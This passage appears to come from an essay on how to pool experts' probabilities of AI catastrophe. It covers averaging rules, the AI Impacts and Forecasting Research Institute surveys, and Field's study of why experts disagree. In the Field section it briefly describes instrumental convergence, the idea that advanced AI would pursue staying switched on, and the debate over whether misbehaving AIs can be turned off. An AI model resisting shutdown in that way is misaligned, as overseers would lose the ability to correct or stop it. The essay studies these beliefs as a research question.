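| Both fail | 1% | 81% | 41% | 25% |
| Only the first fails | 9% | 9% | 9% | 25% |
| Only the second fails | 9% | 9% | 9% | 25% |
| Neither fails | 81% | 1% | 41% | 25% |

Suppose one person gives each of two companies a 90% chance of failure, another gives each 10%, and both treat the failures as independent. Averaging their probabilities gives each company a 50% chance of failure and a 41% chance that both fail, rather than the 25% that independence would imply. Geometric pooling preserves the independence, but it raises the chance that only the first company fails to 25%, although both people put it at 9%.

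Whether 41% is a mistake depends on who is using it. An outsider who thinks one of the two people is right, but has no idea which, should say 41%, because for the outsider both failures depend on who is right, just as the earlier risks depended on how hard alignment is. But if the optimist and the pessimist adopt 50% as a compromise and still think the two failures are independent, they should say 25%.

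### When the average should be more extreme

All three rules give a result between the lowest and highest forecasts, but sometimes the right answer lies outside that range. Suppose three people each started at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and each privately found an independent piece of evidence that triples the odds of catastrophe. Each is now at 3 to 19, or 13.6%, so any average of their forecasts is also 13.6%. Someone who had all three pieces of evidence would multiply the starting odds by 27 and reach 27 to 19, or 59%. If the three had instead read the same report, 13.6% would already reflect everything they knew.

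Dietrich and List conclude that geometric pooling suits people who have the same information, while multiplying opinions, roughly as in the 59% calculation, suits people with private information. They defend linear pooling only as a fair procedure that gives everyone a say, not as a good way to use evidence.

Forecasting teams often can't tell who knows what, so they use a shortcut called extremising, which pushes the average towards 0 or 1. A simple version raises the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. Tetlock's forecasting project found that extremising improved its forecasts of geopolitical events. Squaring the pooled odds of our first five forecasters would cut their pooled probability from 6.1% to 0.4%.

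Extremising this way would probably be a mistake for AI catastrophe. It pushes an average away from 50%, which makes sense if people started near 50% and their evidence moved them from there. The three people who started at 5% all became more worried, but squaring the odds would lower their average from 13.6% to 2.4%, when the right answer was 59%. We would have to know the starting probability to extremise a p(doom) in the right direction, and that probability is a large part of what people disagree about.

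Most people who estimate the risk also share much of their evidence, because they have read many of the same arguments and seen the same model releases. An extreme case is the experiment in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, which put a survey question about extinction to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their overall figure was 10%, but the models learned from overlapping collections of text, presumably including the surveys themselves, so their answers are far from independent.

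Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that everyone shares. Suppose each person's estimate differs from what the evidence supports by a personal error of about 20 points and a common error of 5 points. Averaging 1,580 people's estimates shrinks the personal error to about half a point but leaves the common error at 5. Extremising would usually make the common error larger.

### The AI Impacts surveys

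The figures that journalists quote most often come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that since 2016 has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. Respondents received different wordings at random, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains, and three of the wordings concerned catastrophe.

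| Event in the 2023 question | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

The event in the second row is a special case of the event in the first, so it can't be more probable, but the mean and median probabilities people gave it are both higher. Different people answered each version, so no respondent was necessarily inconsistent. Naming a way for the disaster to happen seems to have made it more believable. The median differed as much between the two versions as it did between this survey and the next.

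That survey ran in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the details. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at one of six venues in 2023, received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the general question, the mean was 18.3% and the median 10%. Across all three versions of the question, the mean among 1,489 people was 18.2%; 51% of them gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

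The median rose from 5% to 10%, while the mean on the same question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Hanania gives the quartiles of the new survey as 1%, 10% and 25%, which suggests that people tend to answer in round numbers. If so, a small shift in answers can move the median from one round number to the next.

Low response rates are a more serious problem. One reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum summary of the 2023 round, thought the round's 15% response rate was too low, because researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey. The reader acknowledged that the organisers had taken steps against this bias and found no sign of it in responses to individual questions. But the effect could be large. The 1,489 answers about catastrophe in the new survey come from about 7.5% of the people invited. If the other 92.5% would have averaged 5%, the mean for everyone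 invited would be about 6% instead of 18%.

Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the survey too, according to Portfolio, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. Hubinger and his colleagues belong to this group.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that the framing of the 2023 question focuses attention on extinction. Portfolio mentions a study of over 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in a free-text answer. This is compatible with the 2023 result, since someone can give catastrophe a 10% probability and still worry more about disinformation. Grace and colleagues warn against treating experts' predictions as a reliable guide to the truth. Their surveys are good evidence that many researchers don't consider the risk negligible, but weak evidence about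 how large it is.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts about AI. According to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, the panel's questions are specific enough for the institute to measure accuracy over time. This gives the panel an advantage over AI Impacts on questions that resolve soon.

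The superforecasters' median of 2.4% for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 isn't directly comparable with the AI Impacts median of 10%, because the questions cover different outcomes. The superforecasters' question includes AI killing a billion people even if the rest recover, which the AI Impacts question excludes. Only the AI Impacts question includes a permanent loss of human power in which nobody dies. The general AI Impacts question also has no deadline.

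An error in one of the panel's reports shows how easily a pooled number can be misinterpreted. The report said that experts gave a 23% probability to rapid AI progress by 2030. The institute had actually asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events most closely matched the rapid scenario, and the average answer was 23%. *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* records that the institute corrected the wording after a critic pointed this out. If every member were certain that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, the average answer would be 23%, but every member would give zero probability to a majority choosing it.

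The panel's forecasters also give reasons, which an average leaves out. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes how they interpreted Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model. Those who expected early government restrictions took it as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived, while those who expected late ones thought that voluntary restraint by companies would make governments less likely to step in. A median date for restrictions would not show that forecasters drew opposite conclusions from the same event.

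### Why experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind experts' disagreement about AI risk. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 (about 10%) replied. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group sees AI as a tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves, and the other sees it as an agent that may develop drives of its own.

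| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Even the industry group leaned towards agreeing with the last statement, and 77% of all respondents agreed. But only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as staying switched on. The people who knew least about such ideas were the least worried. Field takes this to mean that explaining the basic concepts would help, though people who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety. The safety researchers made up only about a tenth of the sample, and most came through a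 single fellowship programme.

If the two clusters are real, people in each share most of their assumptions, so the 111 answers may provide little more independent information than two would. The average would also depend on the mix of respondents. If one cluster's estimates were near 1% and the other's near 40%, the mean would be about 20% with half the sample from each cluster and about 5% with nine-tenths from the less worried one. Almost nobody would hold either figure. These percentages are only an illustration, because Field's clusters come from agreement with statements, but every survey of experts has to decide who counts as an expert, and that choice affects the mix.

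### What the pooled figure represents

None of our first five forecasters believes the probability is 23%. That figure could be the group's belief if the five sat on a committee that had to act as one, and Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak's argument would then give the committee a reason to choose a pooling method that gives the same result whether members update on new evidence before or after pooling. The 1,580 researchers who answered a questionnaire make no decisions together, so it is a stretch to treat 18.3% as their collective belief.

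A pooled figure could instead be an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, if such a chance exists. Averaging works well when many people make independent errors about something they can observe, as when a crowd guesses the weight of an ox. Researchers answering a question about extinction can't observe the chance in this way, and much of their error is probably shared.

The quartiles 1%, 10% and 25% are a much more useful summary of disagreement than either average. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg put the risk at 60–80%, others thought it low, and a third group said too little was known to give an estimate. Any average would have to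 leave out the third group, and someone who saw only the average wouldn't know that group existed.

The right rule for combining experts' probabilities depends on how the decision maker regards the experts. A minister who thinks each of the five forecasters is equally likely to have the right figure should use the mean, for the same reason that a person averages over her own uncertainty about how hard alignment is. Genest and Zidek also describe a more general approach, in which the decision maker treats other people's probabilities as evidence and updates on them. The minister would ask how much likelier the survey's results are if the risk is high than if it is low. If researchers would be only 1.5 times as likely to give such worried answers when the risk is high, a minister who started at 5% should move to about 7%, not 18%. With this method the minister can allow for shared sources and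 for who didn't reply, but has to judge how reliable the experts are.

All of this assumes that people gave probabilities for the same event. If three people shared all of Christiano's views and each picked a different one of his three events as "doom", they would answer 20%, 22% and 46%. Their mean would be 29%, and their answers would span 26 points even though they agreed about AI.

A mean for an event that combines several outcomes can still set an upper limit for one of them. Extinction is part of the event in the AI Impacts question, so a consistent person's probability of extinction alone can't be higher than their answer. The respondents' mean for extinction alone would therefore be at most 18.3%, though the survey doesn't show how far below that it would be. The events in other surveys are broader still. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts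 about 24 AI risks, and they judged that 18 of the risks each had a more than 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. A catastrophe there could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so the result doesn't conflict with the superforecasters' median of 0.1% for AI killing a tenth of humanity by the same year.

Respondents may also have assumed different policies. The Delphi study, in which experts answered over three rounds, specified business as usual, but the general AI Impacts question doesn't mention policy. A reader of Hanania's essay suspected that some optimistic forecasts already factor in a ban or strict regulation. If so, a low average is not an argument against regulating.
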